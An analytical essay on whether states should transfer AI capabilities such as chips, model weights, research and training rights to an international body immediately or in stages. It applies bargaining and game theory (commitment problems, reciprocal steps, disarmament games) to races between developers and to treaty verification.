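# Handing AI capabilities to an international body at once or in stages: effects on the race between developers

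## What would be handed over, to whom, and how fast

International control of artificial intelligence would mean that several states together, rather than one company or one government, hold the most capable AI systems or the means of building them. In the first years of atomic weapons, many scholars and policymakers wanted an international authority to own the dangerous parts of nuclear technology. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) revives this idea for AI under the name International Monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the cutting edge by deliberate agreement. The members could hand everything over on one day, or in steps over months or years. Companies and states would keep competing in the meantime, and the timetable could ease or intensify that competition.

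A developer that gives up capability before its rivals do may fall behind them, while one that waits gives them a reason to keep racing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate dates from late 2025 and assumes a pause, in which the developer keeps everything it owns. A developer that had given its chips away would take longer to recover. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's decision to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it calls a real competitive cost. The company says it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

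### The terms

A *joint body* here means an organisation that several states govern and that holds or controls AI capabilities on their behalf. A *developer* is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems. In a *race*, developers speed up, or spend less on safety, because they fear that another will get ahead. Because the definition depends on this fear, two companies can compete hard on price without racing, and a developer can race against a rival that is making no progress.

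*Transfer* means passing control over a capability to the joint body. In an *immediate transfer*, all the agreed control passes on one date for all members. In a *staged transfer*, control passes in steps, each taken on a set date or once a condition is met, such as a successful inspection. The *transition period* runs from the first step to the last. Moving a country's data centres takes time, so even in an immediate transfer, legal control would in practice change hands on one day and the physical work would follow.

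Under an *unequal transfer*, some members hand over everything at the start while others keep part of what they have. This is easy to confuse with a staged transfer, because a plan can be immediate for one member and slow for the rest. *Verification* is how members check that the others have handed over what they promised, and *breakout* is a member's return to independent development after joining.

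### What a developer can hand over

A joint body could take over five kinds of thing, and they behave very differently once they leave the giver's hands.

| Asset | Can inspectors count it? | Can the giver secretly keep it? | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Yes, at declared sites | Only by hiding hardware | Yes, if they stand on its territory |
| Model weights | The files, but not the copies | Yes, by copying | It need never have lost them, but it cannot recall what others now hold |
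| Research findings | No | Yes, in its researchers' heads | No |
| Staff | Yes | In part: colleagues who stay behind know much of the same | Yes, if they are willing to return |
| Legal right to train | Large training runs, given access to the chips | Through covert or dispersed training | Yes, by leaving the agreement |

Chips most resemble what arms inspectors are used to. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave, and they think this could begin at once if states granted access. They worry more about secret data centres, which may be hard to detect, so they would track chips from the factory onward. This is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography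 machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. A member that had really surrendered its chips would therefore struggle to replace them in secret.

Small hoards of chips are the weak point, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, and inspectors would have to look at ever smaller ones. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities, which was about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. A hoard may also become more useful during the handover. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If better algorithms accounted for all of that fall, and a cheating member had access to them, it could hide a tenth of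 its chips at the start of a two-year transition and by the end use them to train a model that would have needed its whole stock at the start. Cheaper hardware explains some of the fall, so the cheat would gain less than this.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who copies them has the system. A developer that hands over its weights still has them unless it deletes every copy, and inspectors cannot prove that no copy remains. A secret copy could still be useful after the developer had handed over its chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier system in 2024 at around $100 million and the cost of using one at as little as a few cents a time, so far more actors can run such a system than could build it. Scher and Thiergart see promise in securing the weights so well that they never leave a data centre, and then monitoring that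 data centre closely. This suits models trained after the arrangement begins, but it probably comes too late for a model that a company has already kept on its own machines for months.

A hidden copy matters more if the joint body freezes progress, because the copy then remains as good as anything in the world. It falls behind if the body keeps building better systems.

A party might also hand over a weaker model and claim it is its best. Scher and Thiergart discuss using trusted execution environments to show that the model being examined is the one in use. These are sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state.

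Research findings are harder still to hand over, because a team that explains a training method to the joint body still knows it, and nobody outside can tell whether the team has explained everything. Staff transfers are easier to see, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list the movement of leading researchers among the points where governments could exert control. But a researcher who has joined a joint body can resign, and the former employer can hire them again. Checks on both kinds of transfer rely on people. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and both have long been used in arms control and elsewhere.

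The right to train is the only item that can be handed over without moving anything. In the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, members give up all training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform during training) and need approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. A member can give up this right by signing an agreement and resume training almost as quickly if its chips are still in the country. Some rules about training may also be hard to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data as verifiable, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing power.

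A developer that gives up chips becomes weaker but may later get them back. Giving up weights or findings leaves it as strong as before, but it can never again be the only one to have them. The order of transfers therefore matters for any timetable. Suppose two staged plans each run for three years, and the joint body shares what it receives with all members. Starting with weights would help the developers that are behind without restraining the leader, whereas starting with chips would restrain the leader, at least until it seized them back. There is no reason to expect the two plans to have the same effect on the race just because both are staged.

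### What "gradual" can mean

People who recommend a gradual approach may have in mind a short list of capabilities. The joint body might take charge of only the largest training runs, for example, which would give developers an incentive to compete harder on everything else. This is why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues add restrictions on research to their limits on computing power. Without those restrictions, better algorithms would keep raising capability even if computing power stayed within the limits.

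"Gradual" can also refer to membership. In the same draft, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and other states are expected to join later. By the draft's estimate, a deal between only those two, with no enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest actor caught up. Even with gradual membership, the two founders could give up everything on the first day.

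The members might instead give the joint body weak powers at first and strengthen them in stages, starting with information, then adding inspection and finally control. Ho and colleagues list most of these steps, including building consensus about risks, setting safety standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips and models. They present them as functions that different institutions might perform and do not propose a timetable, but the list runs roughly from least to most demanding for members.

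Putting disclosure first assumes that little is lost by sharing information. That is often true, but cyber capabilities are an exception because almost all their value comes from secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that a state compromises its digital arsenal by listing it. For such capabilities, disclosure might be the largest concession in the sequence, and a plan that put it first out of caution would require that concession when trust is lowest.

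Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a reason why the length of the transition could matter, whatever its steps contain. A state or company that does not know whether it will win a race has grounds to prefer rules that limit the race and protect the losers. As it grows confident of winning, it may want such rules less. A long transition gives members time to learn their chances, so a member that accepted the first step without knowing its chances may refuse a later one. A long transition would also let members test the inspections before relying on them completely.

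### Companies and states

Companies and states may each be in a race over AI, and a joint body could affect one race without affecting the other. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. States compete for security and influence. OpenAI similarly distinguishes a commercial view of AI from a national one, and wants competition on both levels to continue under common safety standards.

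The race between companies and the race between states are linked in practice. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes Amodei's plan, which starts with outside evaluators inside the companies, moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries and ends with global coordination. Amodei concedes that the American lead over China limits how far the democracies can slow down in the meantime. On that view, the race between states limits what any agreement between companies can achieve.

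The race between states may be less intense than this implies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that the American government, which has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, has not consistently behaved as if it were racing either. Their evidence on China is mostly public statements and conduct, which would not reveal a secret programme. They also think talk of a race could start one if Beijing came to believe it. If they are right about the present, domestic law could address much of the problem, and a hurried transfer between states would be a response to a race that has barely begun.

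Laws are easier to enforce against companies than treaties are against states. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even a technologically backward jurisdiction can fine a multinational company billions of dollars, whereas states are notorious for breaking treaties. A government could order its companies to hand over their chips by a given date, but no one can give the government that order. Private companies also build the leading systems, so the states signing an agreement would not own most of what they promised. The agreement would therefore have to arrange two handovers, one from companies and one from states, which could go at different speeds. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that governments working on AI rules may notice how far behind the companies they are and try to catch up. An attempt to end the race between companies could then intensify the race between states.

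A joint body of allied democracies might stop its members' companies from racing each other but look to Beijing like a single, more formidable competitor. A body that merged only government projects could leave the race between companies unchanged.

### What there is to go on

No joint body controls frontier AI today. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking member states to begin discussions on a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wanted it in place by the following year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Even if states agreed to that, they would have common rules but still no organisation that holds chips or weights.

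There is no record of such a transfer, fast or slow, and no published study appears to compare the two speeds for AI, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it is theoretical: models of races, work on cooperation in small reciprocal steps, and work on bargaining, especially on the *commitment problem*, where a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Laboratory experiments and simulation games show how people behave when they can start small. The historical cases are attempts to put atomic energy, coal and steel, armies and nuclear forces under common control or common limits. These cases are a better guide to chips than to model weights, because coal and soldiers, like chips, can be in only one place at a time, while weights can be copied. The AI proposals show what their drafters would transfer first. The conduct of developers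 and governments in 2026 shows how rivals responded when one of them held back, although holding back is a smaller step than handing over capabilities.

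## Bargaining theory: when a shift of power makes agreement fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that can roughly foresee how a war between them would end should both gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states sometimes fight anyway, and found two explanations that hold up. States may conceal their strength or resolve because bluffing can win them better terms. They may also know enough about each other but still fail to agree because they cannot trust each other to keep the deal.

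That lack of trust is the commitment problem, and it is worst when power is about to shift. A state that expects to weaken knows that its rival will demand more later. The rival might sincerely offer to hold back, because it also wants to avoid war. But once it is stronger, it will have no reason to honour the offer, and no authority above states can make it do so. The weakening state may therefore fight while its chances are still good. Fearon points out that it may do this even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it wants to avoid the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept.

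Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it had grown stronger. Fearon claims only that this probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

### A worked example

Suppose that two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in each of N periods, and that A is about to weaken. If they fight, the winner takes everything for all remaining periods, and the war reduces each side's total payoff by c, whenever it happens. A would win with probability p₁ now and a lower probability p₂ from the next period on. Both sides know these odds and care as much about later periods as about this one. B makes the offers, and A can accept or fight.

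If A fights now, it can expect N·p₁ − c. If it waits, the most that B can give it this period is everything, which is worth 1. From the next period on, B will offer only enough to stop A from fighting, which is (N−1)·p₂ − c in total. (This assumes that A would still rather fight next period than receive nothing.) So A fights now if

N·p₁ − c > 1 + (N−1)·p₂ − c, or more simply N·p₁ − (N−1)·p₂ > 1.

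The cost of war cancels out because A pays it either way: now on the battlefield, or later through B's lower offers.

Suppose there are two periods and p₁ = 0.8. If p then falls to 0.5, A fights, because fighting is worth 1.6 to A and waiting is worth only 1.5 (before subtracting c from both). If p falls only to 0.65, A does not fight, because waiting is worth 1.65.

The war is wasteful for both. If c is 0.2 and A's chance of winning will fall to 0.5, fighting leaves A with 1.4 and B with 0.2. Both would prefer a deal in which A takes all of the first period and 0.6 of the second, leaving A with 1.6 and B with 0.4. But when the second period comes, B needs to offer A only 0.3 to keep it from fighting. A foresees this and fights, because it expects 1.3 from peace and 1.4 from war.

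Rearranging the inequality shows that peace holds only if A's chances fall by no more than (1−p₁)/(N−1). For p₁ = 0.8, this limit is 0.2 with two periods, 0.05 with five and 0.02 with eleven. The limit shrinks because A loses more by weakening when there are more periods ahead, while B can compensate A in advance with only one period's benefits.

The same calculation works for a decline in several steps. With ten periods, a fall in A's chance from 0.8 to 0.6 leads to war if it happens in one step. War can be avoided if the fall is spread over five steps that grow from about 0.022 to about 0.067. Five equal steps of 0.04 would fail because the first would be too large. Even with the growing steps, B must give A everything in each of the five periods of the decline. This supports a staged transfer, but a demanding one, in which the member that gains power receives no other benefit until the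 transition is over.

Two assumptions matter a great deal. One is that B makes the offers. If A could set the terms in the second period of the two-period example, it could demand 0.7, since B would get only 0.3 by fighting. Peace would then be worth 1.7 to A, so A would not fight. A joint body might preserve peace in a similar way by giving a weakened member a veto or extra votes, if the stronger members could not later ignore those rules.

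The other assumption is that the loss from war is a fixed amount, which becomes trivial compared with a long future. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) assumes instead that war destroys a fixed share d of all future value, and that the declining state makes the offers. If that state is patient enough, it fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1−d). This threshold is about 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of the value and about 0.43 if it destroys three tenths. If war destroys half or more, no fall is large enough to make the state fight. On these assumptions, the safe step does not shrink towards zero as the future lengthens. The formula (1−p₁)/(N−1) is therefore better read as a warning about the direction of the effect than as a way to calculate a timetable.

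### Relative power during a transfer

All these models depend on the two sides' relative power, so a very large transfer could leave the odds unchanged, and a slow one could change them a great deal.

Suppose that A holds 60 units of AI capability and B holds 40, and that each side's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of the capability still in national hands. If both hand over 90% on the same day, A keeps 6 units and B keeps 4, so A's chance is still 0.6. If A instead hands over 15 units a year for three years and B starts only when A has finished, A's chance falls to 0.53 after one year, 0.43 after two and 0.27 after three. On the assumptions of the worked example, with ten periods ahead, the largest first drop from 0.6 that A would accept without fighting is about 0.044. The first year's drop is about 0.07, so A would rather fight than begin the handover.

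A balanced transfer in this sense takes the same proportion from each member. If A and B each gave up 35 units instead, A would keep 25 and B only 5, and A's chance would rise to 0.83.

A nearly complete transfer also makes cheating more rewarding. Five hidden units matter little while the two sides hold 100 between them. But if B hides five units when both sides have supposedly handed over nine tenths, B has 9 against A's 6, and A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.4. An immediate transfer therefore needs good verification from the first day.

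The example also leaves out every kind of power except AI. If A relies on its lead in AI to make up for B's larger army or industry, even a proportional transfer weakens A. An immediate transfer would impose that whole loss in one step.

On the other hand, an immediate transfer might solve the enforcement problem sooner. The commitment problem arises because no third party can guarantee the agreement. A joint body that held nearly all the advanced chips might be able to guarantee it, since a member that broke the rules would have little left to compete with. Under a staged transfer, the body would be weakest at the start, when its members most needed a guarantee.

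Long transitions could also be costly, because members would probably keep reserve programmes running in case the others backed out. Powell describes how such a cost can itself lead to conflict. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ready to retaliate against the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. A reserve AI programme is far cheaper than a nuclear deterrent, but a government that had to fund one every year would also have a reason to want the transition to end.

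Fearon's 1995 article suggests a way to make a staged transfer safer. A state that is gaining power may benefit from giving some of it away, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. He sees an example in older European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make compensating gains. In a staged transfer, B could hand over chips in the same step as A handed over weights, so that neither gained much on the other. Whether repeated small steps also discourage cheating is a question for game theory.

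### Smooth concessions and sudden ones

Territory, like AI capability, is valuable in itself and also makes its owner stronger. A state that gives up land now may therefore face larger demands later. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this as a series of rounds. In each round, one state demands a new division of the land, and the other accepts it or fights. The odds of winning a fight depend on how much land each state held before that round.

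Fearon found that a first concession does not start a slide into war if the states can divide the land as finely as they like and small changes in territory make only small changes in the odds of winning. The state making the demands asks each time for only as much as the other will give up without fighting. In the simplest case, where the chance of winning equals the share of land held, each slice is c(1−δ)², where c is the conceding state's cost of war and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next round compared with this one. If c equals one round's value of all the land, a slice is 1% of the territory when δ is 0.9 and 0.25% when δ is 0.95.

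These concessions keep the peace, but they may still ruin the state that makes them. In the simplest case, that state gives up territory bit by bit until it has none left. If the odds of winning a war depend only weakly on territory, the concessions stop at a rough balance of power. If they depend on it strongly, a state that starts well behind loses everything or nearly everything. A staged transfer of AI capabilities could likewise avoid an open break and still leave one member with no influence.

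War becomes possible when a small piece of land makes a large difference to the balance of power, as a mountain pass might. Fearon's 1995 article gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns did not believe that he would stop there, and the Winter War followed. In the 1996 model, if states can transfer land only in large pieces, a state that cares enough about the future may also prefer war to giving up even the smallest piece. Either war then follows or the existing division freezes.

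Powell doubts that minor obstacles are as dangerous as the 1996 model implies. In that model, a jump of any size in the odds can cause war if the states are patient enough, but only because the cost of war is fixed and so becomes tiny relative to the value of an endless future. If war instead destroys a share d of the value, the odds must jump by at least d/(1−d), the same threshold as before. Few rivers or ridges would change the odds that much.

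A transfer to a joint body differs from both territorial cases because the rival does not receive what the other side gives up. The balance shifts only if the rival keeps more of its own capability or controls the joint body.

### Whether AI capability divides smoothly

Chips are the easiest capability to divide smoothly. A country can hand them over a few thousand at a time, and no single batch is likely to be decisive. A modest lead in AI may also bring only a modest lead in power. Rendall and colleagues allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might develop slowly enough for states to adapt. Some analysts they cite think that espionage would soon wipe out any lead. Fearon himself, in more recent work that they also cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against attacks devised by a superintelligence.

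Transferring model weights is the clearest example of a sudden shift in power, because half of a model's weights are of little use and the model is in effect transferred all at once. AI that improves itself could also shift power suddenly. Rendall and colleagues describe an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors and one state quickly gains a decisive advantage. Some writers fear that such a state could find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence without gaps. A lead of a few months might then matter enormously, although the same lead a year earlier would have meant little.

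Whether a transfer can be gradual depends on the asset. States can probably transfer chips in small steps as long as AI cannot do most of its own research. Transferring model weights is a large step unless the weights are so old that losing them hardly matters. The threshold for rapid self-improvement is the hardest part, because nobody knows where it is or whether it exists. States can therefore choose how many chips to transfer each year, but they cannot be sure that this year's batch will be as harmless as last year's.

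States may also disagree about where the balance of power stands. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. Two states could therefore each believe that a step in the handover had weakened them, and both refuse the next one.

### When the "war" is breakout, sabotage or a faster race

Powell's version of the argument covers more than war between states, so it can apply to the transfer of a data centre even though few people expect that to start a war. He finds the same mechanism in coups, in civil wars and when politicians make a policy less efficient so that their opponents cannot reverse it. In each case, the parties cannot commit themselves to future actions, their relative power is changing, and one of them can secure a lasting share of what they are dividing by an action that wastes part of it.

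Breakout fits this description fairly well. A member that leaves the joint body loses the benefits of joining but keeps whatever capability it has not yet handed over. A member that mainly has chips to surrender therefore has a reason to leave before they are gone, while one that has kept a secret copy of its weights can wait.

Sabotage fits the theory less well than war does, because a rival can rebuild damaged data centres. The attacker gains time but not the lasting share that the winner of a war secures. The prospect of sabotage could still upset an immediate transfer. Powell shows that when striking first brings a large advantage, continuing to negotiate shifts power to the other side, which can then strike. A fixed handover date might create such an advantage if a member could disable its rival's remaining systems just before that date.

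Of the possible counterparts to war in the bargaining model, a faster race fits least well. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the rival can speed up too and the two can return to negotiations a month later. It resembles war only if the winner can turn its lead into lasting control.

These responses also do much less damage than war to the side that chooses them, so they are easier to provoke. By Powell's formula, if war destroys 30% of the value, power must fall by about 0.43 to cause it. If breakout destroyed only 2% and secured a lasting share as war does, a fall of about 0.02 would be enough. These figures are only illustrative, because no one has measured how much value breakout would destroy. Still, a transfer balanced enough to rule out war could shift enough power to make a member leave or start racing.

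### Preventive attack on an AI project

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state builds superintelligence. It argues that both of Fearon's explanations contribute to this risk, but puts more weight on the commitment problem.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting a preventive war over AI. Among the reasons for expecting one, states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the danger of a conflict between the United States and China is already high.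 Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to act in a crisis.

Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, however, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough to destroy a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, because the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

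The nuclear argument is the strongest of these, and it would still hold after further progress in AI, but the others might not. If AI systems were visibly building their successors, policymakers would be less likely to think of superintelligence as science fiction, and the work in the data centres would no longer look harmless. The risk of attack is therefore probably low now and higher later, which counts against a transition long enough to overlap with a period of very rapid progress.

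States outside the joint body, however, could find an immediate transfer more alarming than a staged one, because a merger of allied programmes would suddenly create a stronger competitor. A staged merger would give them time to join or to negotiate limits on what the new body could do, but also time to prepare an attack.

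## Game theory of small reciprocal steps

A handover that preserves the balance of power can still fail, because each side may hope to receive the other's share while keeping its own. One remedy is to divide the exchange into small steps. If each side hands over a tenth and then checks whether the other has done the same, neither can lose more than a tenth by trusting, and each still has most of the bargain to gain by continuing. The economist Thomas Schelling made this case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and game theorists have since worked out when it succeeds.

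### An exchange in ten steps

Suppose A and B each agree to give up one unit of AI capability. Each side loses 2 by giving up its own unit and gains 3 when the other gives up its unit, so a completed exchange leaves both with a net gain of 1. If they exchange everything at once, a side that keeps its unit while the other gives its unit up gains 3, and the other side loses 2. Each side is better off keeping its unit whatever the other does, so neither gives anything up.

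Now the two sides make the exchange in n equal steps, moving at the same time, and each stops for good once the other misses a step. Each side loses c by giving a whole unit and gains b by receiving one. A side that cheats at step k receives the other's piece and keeps its own, which saves it c/n. It forfeits (b−c)(n−k)/n, the net gain it would have made from the remaining steps. With ten steps, b = 3 and c = 2, cheating at step 1 saves 0.2 and forfeits 0.9. The two amounts are equal at step 8, and cheating at step 10 forfeits nothing.

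When the steps are taken one at a time, each is safe as long as at least c/(b−c) more are to follow. In this example that means two more steps, whatever the total. The last two steps are therefore always at risk, but adding steps reduces the share of the capability they cover, from a fifth in a ten-step plan to a fiftieth in a hundred-step plan. A smaller gap between b and c puts more steps at risk. If b were 2.2, each step would need ten more to follow, so a ten-step plan would fail at the start.

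### The last step

Each side expects the other to keep its last piece at step 10, so neither has any future cooperation to protect at step 9, and both cheat there too. The same reasoning then applies to step 8 and every earlier step, so the exchange never begins. A treaty with a dated schedule encourages this reasoning because everyone knows which step is last. The argument assumes that each side reasons all the way back to step 1 and expects its rival to do the same, and only experiments can show whether people behave that way.

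A penalty from outside the exchange would stop the unravelling, and a smaller penalty is enough if the transfer is staged. In a single exchange, the penalty would have to exceed 2, which is what a member loses by handing over everything. In ten steps, anything above 0.2 is enough. The members also need the penalty only for the last two steps, when a joint body would already hold at least four fifths of what they had promised. A staged transfer leaves the body weakest at the start, but in this example the members do not need its protection then, because the prospect of the remaining steps gives them enough reason to cooperate.

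A continuing benefit from membership has the same effect if a member that cheats loses it. For example, the joint body could give members access to its own models only once they had handed over everything. Benefits that a member would get anyway do not help. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) gives an example in which each player's benefit doubles when the other finishes. Neither ever finishes, however patient they are, because a player's own last step does not bring about that benefit. Relief from fear of a rival's programme seems to be a benefit of this kind, since a member is safer once its rival has disarmed, whether or not the member has disarmed too.

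The benefit of staying may also grow over time. Chisik (1998) models trade agreements in which countries specialise and invest in serving each other's markets. Those investments make leaving more expensive, so cooperation starts slowly and then deepens. A company that rebuilt its products around the joint body's models might likewise find independence less attractive each year.

### Steps that nobody can undo

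Cooperation also doesn't unravel if the exchange has no fixed last step, because a side that defects always loses the other side's future steps. But a side with a limited amount to hand over can't take equal steps forever, so the steps must shrink.

Lockwood and Thomas modeled how fast two players can increase cooperation when neither can reverse it. Each player chooses a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. A player's payoff falls as its own level rises and increases with the other's. In an ordinary repeated game, a player can punish cheating by withdrawing cooperation. When steps are irreversible, it can only withhold further increases that it had promised. A jump straight to full cooperation would leave no increases to withhold, so the players would not make it. They have to raise their levels gradually, and they never quite reach full cooperation.

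If the cost c and benefit b per unit stay constant, the largest share that each side can have handed over after t steps is 1 − aᵗ, where a = c/(δb) and δ is, as before, the value of the next period relative to this one. With c = 2 and b = 3, the shares are as follows.

| δ | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30% | 83% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 60% | 84% |
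| 0.7 | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2/3 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Impatient governments can still cooperate if the steps come quickly. A government that values next year at only 0.6 of this year would hand over nothing if the steps were annual. If the steps were quarterly, δ would be about 0.88 per step, and the government could start by handing over roughly a quarter of its capability. But each side must check whether the other has taken its step before taking the next, so the speed of inspections limits how quickly the steps can come.

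The assumption of constant costs and benefits is favourable, because a country may find its last chips much harder to give up than its first, while its rival gains little extra safety from them. Lockwood and Thomas show that cooperation then stops short of the best level, because the gain from a further joint step shrinks almost to nothing while the benefit of skipping it does not. In one of their examples, full cooperation is 1, but the players approach only δ, the discount factor. With δ at 0.8, they start at 0.4 and never pass 0.8. More patient players get closer to full cooperation, but a staged transfer of this kind would probably leave every member with some capabilities in reserve.

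Being able to undo some of their earlier contributions helps the players cooperate. It makes cheating more tempting, because a cheat can take back earlier contributions as well as withhold new ones, but it also makes punishment harsher. Lockwood and Thomas find that the harsher punishment outweighs the temptation when the players can reverse a small part of their cooperation, and that in the constant-cost case it does so at any degree of reversibility.

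Full reversibility can even remove the need for stages. Suppose that the cost of 2 and the benefit of 3 recur in each period while the units remain handed over. If A and B hand over everything on the first day, each gains 1 per period for ever by staying in, while cheating brings 3 once and nothing afterwards. Staying in is at least as good as cheating if 1/(1−δ) is at least 3, so δ must be at least 2/3. An irreversible staged plan needs the same δ to begin at all, so in this model players patient enough to start one could instead hand over everything at once if the transfer were reversible.

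The result suggests handing over different assets on different timetables. Chips that stay on the giver's territory are fairly easy to take back, so this model gives little reason to hand them over slowly. A team cannot take back a training method it has explained, so research findings are better shared in instalments. However, the model leaves out the commitment problem. If a member's rival has grown stronger in the meantime, the member may be unable to punish it by taking its own chips back. Lockwood and Thomas also assume identical players, each with a single kind of action, and the United States and China do not fit that description.

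### When the other side may be a cheat

The discussion so far has assumed that each side knows what the other stands to gain, but a government may not know whether its partner wants the joint body to succeed or is waiting for a good moment to betray it. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a partnership in which both sides face this uncertainty and decide together how fast to raise the stakes. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) explains that willing partners can always build lasting cooperation by starting small, however strongly each at first suspects the other of being a cheat. A betrayal at low stakes does little damage and exposes the cheat.

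Raising the stakes too quickly makes early cooperation a poor test of trustworthiness, because a cheat will wait until betrayal is worth more. In Hua and Watson's model, a manager sets the stakes in each period and a worker either cooperates or betrays, which ends the relationship. Suppose that the discount factor δ is 0.9, so that cooperating for ever at full stakes is worth ten times one period of it. A worker who gains twenty times as much from betraying as from cooperating for one period at the same stakes will betray eventually, but he will do it now, while the stakes are low, only if they rise by no more than about 5.6% per period. At that rate, it takes 56 increases to reach full stakes from a twentieth of them, and 26 from a quarter. A three-year handover in annual steps would raise the stakes much faster, so good behaviour in the first year would be weak evidence of good behaviour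 in the third.

A firm schedule may separate cheats from willing partners sooner. In Watson's later article, *Starting Small and Commitment*, the two types separate quickly in the outcomes that serve the partners best, unlike in the 1999 model, where the partners can renegotiate as they learn about each other. This is a reason to make a timetable hard to reopen, although a firm timetable usually also has a known last step.

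These models fit AI less well where cheating goes undetected. If a state hands over its model weights but hides a copy, its partner carries on cooperating and learns nothing from the low-stakes period. The models also treat each player's motives as fixed from the start. A government that joined in good faith may lose an election or make a breakthrough halfway through, and its early conduct is then a poor guide to what it will do next.

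### Giving up options in turn

Disarmament often means giving up an option completely, and rivals may take turns doing this. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) studies players who take turns ruling out some of their own moves. When one player declines to rule out any more, they play the game that remains. In the example below, player A's payoff is listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B plays "painful" |
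|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A plays "painful" | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Without disarmament, both defect and get 1. Suppose A starts by giving up the option to defect. If they played at this point, B would defect, and A would answer with the painful move because 0.5 is better than 0. B would then get only 0.5, so it prefers to give up defection too. Cooperation is now the best move for both, and each gets 3. A can foresee this, so it is willing to go first.

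The plan depends on the threat of the painful move, even though nobody ever plays it. Without that threat, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which B could defect against a disarmed A and get a payoff of 4. A country that gave up its AI programme first would need a similar threat, perhaps a ban on chip exports that would hurt both economies, and would have to keep it available until the other country had finished giving up its own programme.

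Keeping a means of punishment can delay the benefits of disarming. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) analyses a simplified version of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for having fewer armies. If all players keep their armies until the last turn, nobody disarms early and gets exploited, but they collect the reward only once. They collect more by disbanding sooner, but only if they can still act together against anyone who rebuilds. After an immediate transfer of AI capabilities, members of a joint body would also need to be able to act together against any member that rebuilt its own, unless the body itself could stop that member.

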